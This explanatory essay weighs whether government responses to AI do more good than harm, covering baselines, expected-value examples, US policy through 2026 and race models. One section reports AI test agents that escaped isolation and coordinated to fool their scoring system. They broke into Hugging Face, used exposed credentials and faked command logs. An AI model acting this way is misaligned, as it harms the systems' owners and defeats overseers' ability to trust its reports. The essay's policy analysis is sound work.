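# Whether Government Responses to AI Do More Good Than Harm, Overall and at the Margin

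## What does it mean for government responses to AI to be net positive?

A government response to artificial intelligence (AI) is anything a state does because of AI. The term is wider than "regulation" and includes safety rules, research money, limits on chip exports, investigations, military contracts and informal pressure on companies. If a state passes a safety law and also pays for a military AI programme, an assessment of its response should cover both.

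Many people who worry about AI think government responses are probably, though not obviously, good on balance. The case for acting usually starts from a market failure, where private incentives lead to a worse result than is attainable. For example, a company saves money by cutting its safety testing short, while other people may bear most of the harm from an accident. Government action can also fail, either by missing its aim or by doing more harm than good. One cause of such government failure is regulatory capture, in which an industry influences the rules or the regulators to serve its own interests.

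Some people who share the worry about AI think the harm from government failure would outweigh the good that governments could do. *AI regulation is unsafe*, an essay posted on forums where people discuss AI risk, argues that governments have strong incentives towards short-sightedness, violent competition with other governments, and transfers to small, well-organised groups. It concludes that their involvement would probably worsen the most dangerous parts of AI and limit the benefits. A commenter replied that nearly all the AI policy people they regularly spoke to had thought about how regulation could turn out net negative. This reflects only one person's contacts, but it suggests that some supporters of government action have at least considered the case against it.

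### Two questions inside one claim

Government responses to AI can be net positive in two senses. They are net positive overall if the whole expected set of responses is better than no AI-specific government action, with general law still in place. They are net positive at the margin if a little more response than people now expect, or an earlier or stricter one, would improve outcomes.

Someone can be fairly hopeful about government responses to AI overall and still be wary of a general push for more, as Matthew Barnett was in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He expected substantial regulation whether or not people worried about AI campaigned for it. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent probability that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He therefore wanted campaigners to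 work on the quality of the rules, not on whether rules happen at all. He feared that hasty rules might reduce some AI risk while making other things much worse.

Barnett wrote soon after President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies training large models to share the results of safety tests with the government. The next administration overturned the order. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), it had been the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at the work of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers). "More than now expected" therefore meant something different in 2025 than in 2023, so any answer to the marginal question needs to specify a date.

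### Five kinds of response

Restricting means forbidding or limiting something, as the United States does with exports of advanced chips. Monitoring means finding out what developers are building, for instance by requiring them to hand over test results. Promoting means helping the technology advance, for instance by subsidising data centres. Using means buying and running AI systems, for example in the armed forces. Taking control means directing development itself, as a state-run project to build advanced AI would.

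Governments can take control of AI to different degrees. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes a government that monopolises the computing power needed for the largest training runs. Such a government could in effect ban those runs outside its own project without nationalising any company.

The Global Network Initiative, a human rights body that works with technology companies, sorts government responses differently, into "hard" governance, "soft" governance, investment, procurement and use, and "diffuse and informal" interventions. The five kinds above are sorted by aim, so informal pressure is not a separate kind. An official's phone call can be a way to restrict, monitor or take control. A measure can also belong to two kinds. A limit on chip exports restricts foreign buyers and, if it works, promotes the lead of domestic developers. People who disagree about export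 limits are sometimes judging different effects of the same policy.

### Compared with what?

Judging whether a government response makes things better or worse requires a baseline, the course of events to compare it with. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer from the White House office that reviews federal rules (the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs), defines the baseline as the agency's best assessment of the world without the action, which should include a forecast of how the economy and the relevant markets would change anyway. The primer summarises the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's standing guidance on such analysis. That version is in force again because the White House budget office dropped a 2023 revision in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

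The forecast matters a great deal for AI because the technology will keep changing while a government decides. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, highlights the circular's warning that an analyst who assumes fixed technology when change is likely will overstate both the benefits and the costs of a rule. Frontier developers already publish their own safety policies. If a new law requires a test that a developer would have run anyway, neither the test's findings nor its costs are effects of the law. If nobody knows whether the developer would have run it, the Mercatus Center advises using several baselines.

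Any baseline for judging government responses to AI already includes some government. Courts hear claims from people injured by products, and laws on fraud, competition and negligence apply to a company whether or not it sells AI. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs lists product-liability suits, antitrust enforcement, state regulation and voluntary action by firms as alternatives that an agency must consider before it writes a new federal rule. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, notes in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that every computer system built now is already subject to policies that took decades to develop.

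The comparison is between general law plus AI-specific action and general law alone. Showing that ordinary liability would deal with some harm is therefore an argument against a special AI rule, but not against having a state at all. Likewise, defenders of AI rules cannot count a fraud conviction that prosecutors would have won under general law. Some cases are harder to classify. When a regulator opens an inquiry into AI companies under a decades-old consumer law, it is using a general power, but the inquiry counts as a response because the regulator is acting because of AI.

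The official method covers versions of both the absolute and the marginal question. An agency writing a rule that largely restates a new statute should compare it with the world before the statute, while an agency amending an existing rule should normally use that rule as the baseline. The agency should also compare its preferred option with at least one stricter and one looser version. The method is limited here because it suits a single rule with known contents. It also focuses on effects within the United States and reports effects abroad separately, but much of the argument about AI concerns how other governments will respond.

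### What counts as better

Government responses to AI can affect at least four things. They can change the risk of catastrophe, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the amount of everyday harm, such as fraud, discrimination and accidents. Rules can also delay or prevent benefits such as treatments and safer vehicles. Finally, government responses can change how power is distributed among states, companies and citizens.

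A government response to AI can improve one outcome and worsen another. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs uses the term "countervailing risk" for an adverse effect outside the direct cost of a rule, such as when a fuel-economy standard for light trucks makes them less safe. *Radical Optionality* describes a similar tradeoff in AI policy. Strict precaution gives weight to irreversible dangers, but it may push development into places with less oversight and delay solutions to pressing social problems.

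People who accept the same facts can therefore reach different verdicts. Everyone might agree, for example, that a licensing law would slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe, delay useful products by six months and give a ministry the power to block new models. Someone who puts survival far above everything else would support the law, but someone who mainly fears concentrated state power might oppose it, as might a patient waiting for a treatment.

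In real disputes, the parties usually differ about the facts as well. Casado thinks AI has so far proved "tremendously safe" and that investing in it aggressively may be the best policy for human welfare. At the other end, If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, which comes from people who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, argues that it depends on how governments get involved and how soon. In their view, a government that speeds up the race makes things worse.

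In a dispute among people worried about AI in the comments on *AI regulation is unsafe*, one commenter contrasts those who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 per cent with those who put it above 80 per cent. The commenter thinks regulation strong enough to satisfy the second group might itself cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments prove worse than companies at making AI systems safe. The commenter is unsure how likely that is, but the lower a person's estimate of the danger from AI itself, the greater the danger from a powerful state is by comparison.

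Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, put much of their weight on liberty and accountability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they accept that people can misuse AI to do harm and still argue against "extraordinary" measures. For them a measure is more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

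- it restricts activity because of harms that people anticipate and nobody has yet demonstrated;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses;
- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather see governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, by helping hospitals and power grid operators find their security flaws or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They say resilience needs legislation, funding and coordination between agencies, all of which are government responses to AI if AI is the reason for them. They therefore object to some government responses and want more of others.

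### An example with invented numbers

Economists combine good and bad possibilities into one verdict by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The numbers below are made up for illustration. Zero is the value of the baseline world, which has general law but no AI-specific government action. In this example, government responses lead to one of three outcomes: useful rules, ineffective rules that impose burdens and achieve little, or state racing, in which governments push AI forward to beat one another. Suppose more public pressure on governments then lowers the probability of ineffective rules by 0.05 and raises the probability of racing by the same amount.

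| Outcome | Value | Probability now | Contribution now | Probability with more pressure | Contribution with more pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rules | +4 | 0.50 | +2.00 | 0.50 | +2.00 |
| Ineffective rules | −1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| State racing | −5 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Total | | 1.00 | +0.70 | 1.00 | +0.50 |

The whole set of responses is worth having in both columns because both totals are above zero, but the extra pressure did harm by lowering the total from +0.7 to +0.5. So "government action on AI is good" and "more pressure for action is bad" can both be true.

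The overall effect can also be negative while the marginal effect is positive. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for useful rules, 0.3 for ineffective rules and 0.4 for racing. The total is then 1.2 − 0.3 − 2.0, or −1.1, so the world would have been better off without any AI-specific action. If more pressure moves 0.05 of probability from racing to useful rules, the total rises to −0.65. Someone who wishes governments had never taken an interest in AI should still welcome that pressure, because a world without their interest is no longer possible.

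The sign of the marginal effect depends only on which outcomes become more or less likely. In the table, moving 0.05 of probability from an outcome worth −1 to one worth −5 causes a loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, whether the total is +70 or −70. Moving it to useful rules instead would have produced a gain of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If pressure moves some probability each way, it helps on balance only when more than four ninths of that probability, about 44 per cent, goes to useful rules. Settling the marginal question therefore requires an estimate of that split, for which past responses provide only indirect evidence.

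The weights matter as much as the probabilities. If the probabilities in the "now" column stay the same and only the value of racing changes, the total is zero at −8.5 and negative at anything worse. If extinction is worth −1,000, an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of it lowers the total by a full point, more than the entire +0.7. This is why people who take extinction seriously spend so much of their time on small changes in its probability.

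Excessive strictness, like racing, can make a government response harmful at the margin even when it is net positive overall. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs notes that a rule's benefits and costs typically both rise with its strictness. Net benefit is usually greatest where one more step of strictness adds as much cost as benefit. Beyond that point, each further step does harm, even if the rule as a whole is still better than none. Timing matters in a similar way, since a later compliance date can sometimes cut costs a good deal and benefits only a little.

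*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that societies probably underinvest in AI safety, so additional preventive effort plausibly brings positive marginal returns. That may well be right, but the argument is about prevention by anyone. It does not settle whether government responses are net positive, because pressure on a government can produce a subsidy or a weapons programme as well as prevention.

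### "Marginal risk" is a different idea

In AI policy, the word "marginal" most often appears in "marginal risk", which is unrelated to the marginal question about governments. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* defines marginal risk as how much a model increases risk compared with some baseline, such as a would-be attacker having no AI model. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies the idea in the same way, saying that a model poses heightened marginal risk when it is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. If a chatbot gives a criminal only what a search engine already gives, its marginal risk is close to zero. Casado uses the term for a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental shift in policy, and he wants governments to depart from existing rules only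 once they understand the marginal risks of AI.

The answer again depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. Ten successive models can each add little risk over the previous one but together add a great deal over the technology of 2023. GovAI reports that some companies now measure risk against their competitors and have provisions that let them lower their safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Marginal risk is BS* objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total.

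The total risk can thus be high even if each model's marginal risk is low, and a low marginal risk doesn't show whether a little more government action would help. Casado's proposal is about which dangers deserve new rules. A government could follow it fully and still write those rules badly, or start a race with a rival state while writing them.

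## When governments react to AI, what do they do?

Past government responses to AI are the obvious evidence for how likely different responses are in future. The United States matters most because most frontier developers are American. Federal policy there has changed direction more than once since 2023, so an estimate based on any single year would soon have been wrong.

### US federal policy since 2023

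The duty to share safety test results under President Biden's executive order of October 2023 lasted about fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had never written the duty into law, so a new president could end it by revoking the order.

The states had meanwhile begun writing their own AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans in Washington wanted to stop this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The measure passed the House, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget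 bill. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) describes how Trump and House Republican leaders tried again in November through the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. On 20 March 2026 the White House released a framework for legislation. In it, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).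 It also called for protections for children and for consumers facing higher energy costs.

In early June Trump signed another order, which set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models. Companies can choose whether to take part, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order restored some federal monitoring, but not the legal duty that developers had in 2023. The federal government put most of its effort into promoting AI, partly by restricting what the states could do.

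### The preemption dispute and the FRONTIER Act

The case for preemption is mostly about cost. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so that model may have to comply with the laws of fifty states, and the strictest state can set the rule for everyone. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

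Opponents of federal preemption say that only the states are making rules. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because Congress has stalled while states have acted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a legal objection from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, which argues that only Congress, not the president or the Federal Trade Commission, could override state AI law. The commission had asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

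Federal pressure may have changed state AI law even without a federal statute. A Utah House bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents cleared a committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate majority leader, in a letter with no legal force, that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before courts had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, since both states also faced local opposition or concerns about costs.

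The main attempt at a federal safety law began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft. It would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

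Two software industry groups supported the draft, while the trade union federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups attacked its preemption clause. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Its drafters then split it up so that it would not have to pass through up to eight committees as a single bill. By September, eleven of the resulting bills had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

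The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and would require them to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power is much stronger than anything in Biden's order because the government could stop a developer, not just ask what it had found.

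As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding only weaker state rules. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within five, which the original bill would have blocked. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

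In sixteen months, the leading proposal in Congress went from a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a bill that would let stricter state laws stand. The Democrats' victory in the November elections helps explain the last step, but Republicans still held the White House, and the president could veto the bill.

### Britain and China

Other governments have chosen different mixes. The United Kingdom decided in 2023 to rely on its existing regulators and a set of general principles, and it founded a public institute to test advanced models. In 2024 ministers promised legislation on the most powerful models, then repeatedly put it off. China adopted binding rules for companies early. Since August 2023 it has required providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion to register their algorithms and carry out a security assessment, but much of what the authorities check for is political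 content. The European Union went furthest towards a general law with its AI Act.

Strictness alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a response reduces the risk of catastrophe. China's record also matters to the American debate because many people in the United States assume that Beijing would let its companies race ahead. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a country that tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

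### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The break-in is a good example of a warning incident, a visible AI failure or misuse that falls short of catastrophe but could move governments to act.

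OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to attack computer systems. It launched about 10,000 agents, according to Senate testimony by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files about how to fool the system that scored their performance. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

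The agents also faked records of the commands they had run in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), though METR described the faking as small in scale. In late July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It later added that the models had used exposed passwords or keys to get into accounts on four other services.

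Most of the public detail comes from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, who spent six days at OpenAI. They looked mainly at one week in July and did not establish when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, nevertheless wrote that OpenAI knew and let the tests continue. He also complained that the investigators could not question the internal model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity. The government had no investigators of its own at OpenAI, so for the time being it was relying on what the company had agreed to show the three researchers.

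### What Washington did by early December

The main public steps at federal level, in order of date, were these:

- 23 July: Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after publishing the draft it came from.
- Late July: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*.
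- By 11 August: 51 House Democrats had signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped from test environments. They also called for hearings, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- 24 August: House members had asked for OpenAI's incident logs by this date. OpenAI provided some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).
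- 9 September: Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent a letter of his own, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.
- September: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.
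- 29 September: Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 30 September: Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Altman declined an invitation to testify.
- 4 October: Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).
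- November: House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to look into the causes of future incidents and inform Congress's response. Trahan published her outline of the new FRONTIER Act.
- By 1 December: Democrats preparing to take over committees had promised a long series of technology investigations, which Hendrix and Jackson (2026) track in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

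None of these steps gave an AI developer a new legal duty. The bills had not become law, and on 4 December there was no clear consensus on what a final law would contain or whether it should override state rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The letters asked for information but lacked the force of a subpoena. Mother Jones calls the Senate investigation a "mild concession" to growing opposition to the industry. That may be too dismissive, because the hearing put outside experts' testimony on the public record. But OpenAI's partial answer to the House shows how little a request achieves when a company does not want to comply.

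The accord comes closest to a safety rule. It asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent committee of the board responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that companies are specifically expected to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, apparently in response to the events of July. But the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method of testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it and said it was only "a start".

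Several developers already work with outside evaluators, so the accord may add little beyond the board committee and some embarrassment for a company that later backs out. The FRONTIER Act overlaps with the accord on outside audits, so a fair part of the disagreement in Washington is about enforcement rather than what careful developers should do.

General law also applies to AI companies. On the same day as the accord, Liu reports, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Such a case is part of the baseline, and it may be a poor substitute for a rule. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that criminal statutes have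 traditionally depended on proving human intent, which is difficult when an autonomous system did the damage.

Some of the response was about staying ahead of other countries. Trump said Clayton's group would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The same group will review how the government learns about breaches and hacks, which could be useful. The incident may therefore have made both useful rules and a race between states more likely.

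Washington created no new duties, although it can act quickly. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. It already had the legal power to control exports, and a scandal involving Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had put it under pressure. Nobody in the executive branch already had a similar power to order a developer to change how it tests its agents.

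### Two predictions

In 2022 and 2023, two people who worry about AI made nearly opposite predictions about how governments would behave. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, expected little from them even after a visible failure (So8res, 2022, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*). Matthew Barnett argued a year later that society would give AI risk something close to the attention it deserves.

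Soares argued that after Covid, governments should have found it fairly easy to stop gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Millions of people had just died, few people have a strong interest in the research, and governments often fund it themselves. Yet in his view the people who tried to change policy had achieved "approximately nothing". He considered AI a harder case because the commercial interests are enormous and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to do better with AI should explain why sensible advisers will have much more influence than they had in 2021.

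Daniel Kokotajlo, who would testify at Hawley's hearing four years later, replied that a government can be good at one task and bad at an easier one. He considered Covid a single example and thought it left perhaps a 10 per cent hope that governments would behave sanely on AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* listed cases where governments had acted strongly, including their responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Y2K computer bug, and their tracking of asteroids. The commenter thought government action depended on whether a threat affects decision-makers personally, how sudden the harm is, and whether officials have options ready. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a much harder problem than anything on that list, so governments would have to do better than any government ever has.

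Barnett gave three reasons for his optimism: people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI would improve visibly over several years, and people naturally care about AI not killing everyone. He was arguing against stories in which the public hardly notices AI disasters. In one of them, by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, an AI model hacks a large computing cluster, and people forget this kind of news within days.

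Barnett was right about attention. More than four months after the break-in, members of Congress were still writing bills about it, and both Republicans and Democrats wanted answers. Hobbhahn testified at the Senate hearing that "these are our warning shots". This attention is consistent with Soares's view, which was that noticing would not lead to the hard decisions. The record to early December fits his view better on that point. No federal law had passed, the president's main response was voluntary, and several senators cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

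Barnett's prediction that rules would tighten as AI became more powerful has so far fared poorly at the federal level. Biden's order was one of his main pieces of evidence, but developers had fewer federal duties in December 2026 than in December 2023, even though their models were far more capable. State laws partly make up for this. His forecast of sensible rules on detecting deception is still open because it runs until 2035, and in the June draft, developers were asked how they would manage the risk of a model getting around oversight. He also feared that governments would rush into badly designed rules. That fear is untested in Washington because the rush there has not produced any rules.

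Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers who criticised Soares's argument in comments on the LessWrong post, also said they had always hoped a warning incident would change AI companies more than governments. Later events fit that view fairly well. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly discussing a slowdown, and six companies had promised to bring in outside auditors. But on the day of the accord OpenAI also presented new products meant to make AI more independent, so it is hard to say how much the companies' behaviour had changed.

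### Why one incident cannot settle it

The lack of a new law by December is weak evidence because both sides could have expected it. One commenter on the Forum copy of Soares's post noted that activists normally allow six to ten years to get a significant reform enacted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soares's view implied a 90 per cent chance of no new federal duty within five months and Barnett's implied a 70 per cent chance. After seeing no such duty, someone who started with the two views equally likely should raise the probability of Soares's from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. A binding law passed by October would have shifted the odds much more, from even to three to one in favour of Barnett, because the chance of one was 30 per cent on his view and only 10 per cent on Soares's.

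It is also impossible to isolate the effect of the break-in. In the same period, Anthropic and Meta reported breaches by their own agents, and two researchers publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. An election and the Nvidia scandal followed. The FRONTIER Act would probably have reached Congress without any of these events, since its authors had published most of the ideas in June. The break-in may have strengthened the November version, but the election may have done so too.

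A different incident might have provoked a different reaction. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and the victim was another technology company. An attack that cut off a city's water might get a law through Congress in weeks, and that law could be useful or it could be the hasty kind that Barnett feared. The record also ends before two relevant events. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will gain the power to subpoena companies that have so far chosen how to respond to letters. Clayton's group has 120 days to produce its report, so it is due around February.

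## What would happen if governments did less?

The US government's slow response to the Hugging Face break-in would matter little if AI companies behaved well without new rules. They would still face lawsuits, customers who can leave and investors who dislike scandals, and many of their staff want to avoid a catastrophe. The case for government action is that these pressures fall short in predictable ways, especially in preventing the largest accidents.

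### Where private incentives fall short

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety test costs a developer $50 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $10 billion of damage, nearly all of it to people who have no dealings with the developer. The test is therefore worth $100 million to society, twice what it costs. But if the developer would lose only $1 billion, the test is worth just $10 million to the developer, so it has a financial reason to skip the test.

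Liability law can fix this if the company has enough assets to pay for the damage. If courts would make it pay for all $10 billion, the test would be worth $100 million to the company as well. But a company with $3 billion in assets can lose at most $3 billion, so the test would be worth only $30 million to it, which is still less than the test's cost. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect.

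Trout asked which AI companies could survive a sudden bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while several smaller developers probably could not. It was unclear in mid-2025 whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, and both have grown a great deal since. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, had previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that other problems matter more. But the $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can afford, and a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI could cost far more. Lawsuits would also be impossible after human extinction.

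Even a company that could pay may cut a three-month test short because a rival might release first and take its customers. A startup that loses money every month may worry more about falling behind than about an accident that will probably never happen. Competition also weakens the incentive to do basic safety research, since rivals can copy a method that one company paid to develop. In a survey of machine-learning experts that Trout cites, 70 per cent thought safety research should have a higher priority.

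Finally, developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. A customer can see that a chatbot makes things up, but can't check whether an unreleased model would break out of a test environment. Courts usually learn about such problems only after the damage is done. Even developers are sometimes unsure how risky their models are. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from them is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. It supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

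Trout notes that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the industry. But a government can compel a company to disclose what it knows, and it can set the same requirement for every developer in its territory. The power to set a common requirement matters more for limiting races between developers, because a company that takes extra care on its own may fall behind.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some number µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

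Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, one of *n* teams can raise its chance of winning by ε/µ if it lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), so the teams settle there. If µ is at least *en*, they choose complete safety.

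Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ at 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all precautions, gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
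| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More competitors and more enmity make things worse in every row here. More surprisingly, knowledge of teams' capabilities also makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak will risk low safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, and that lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams.

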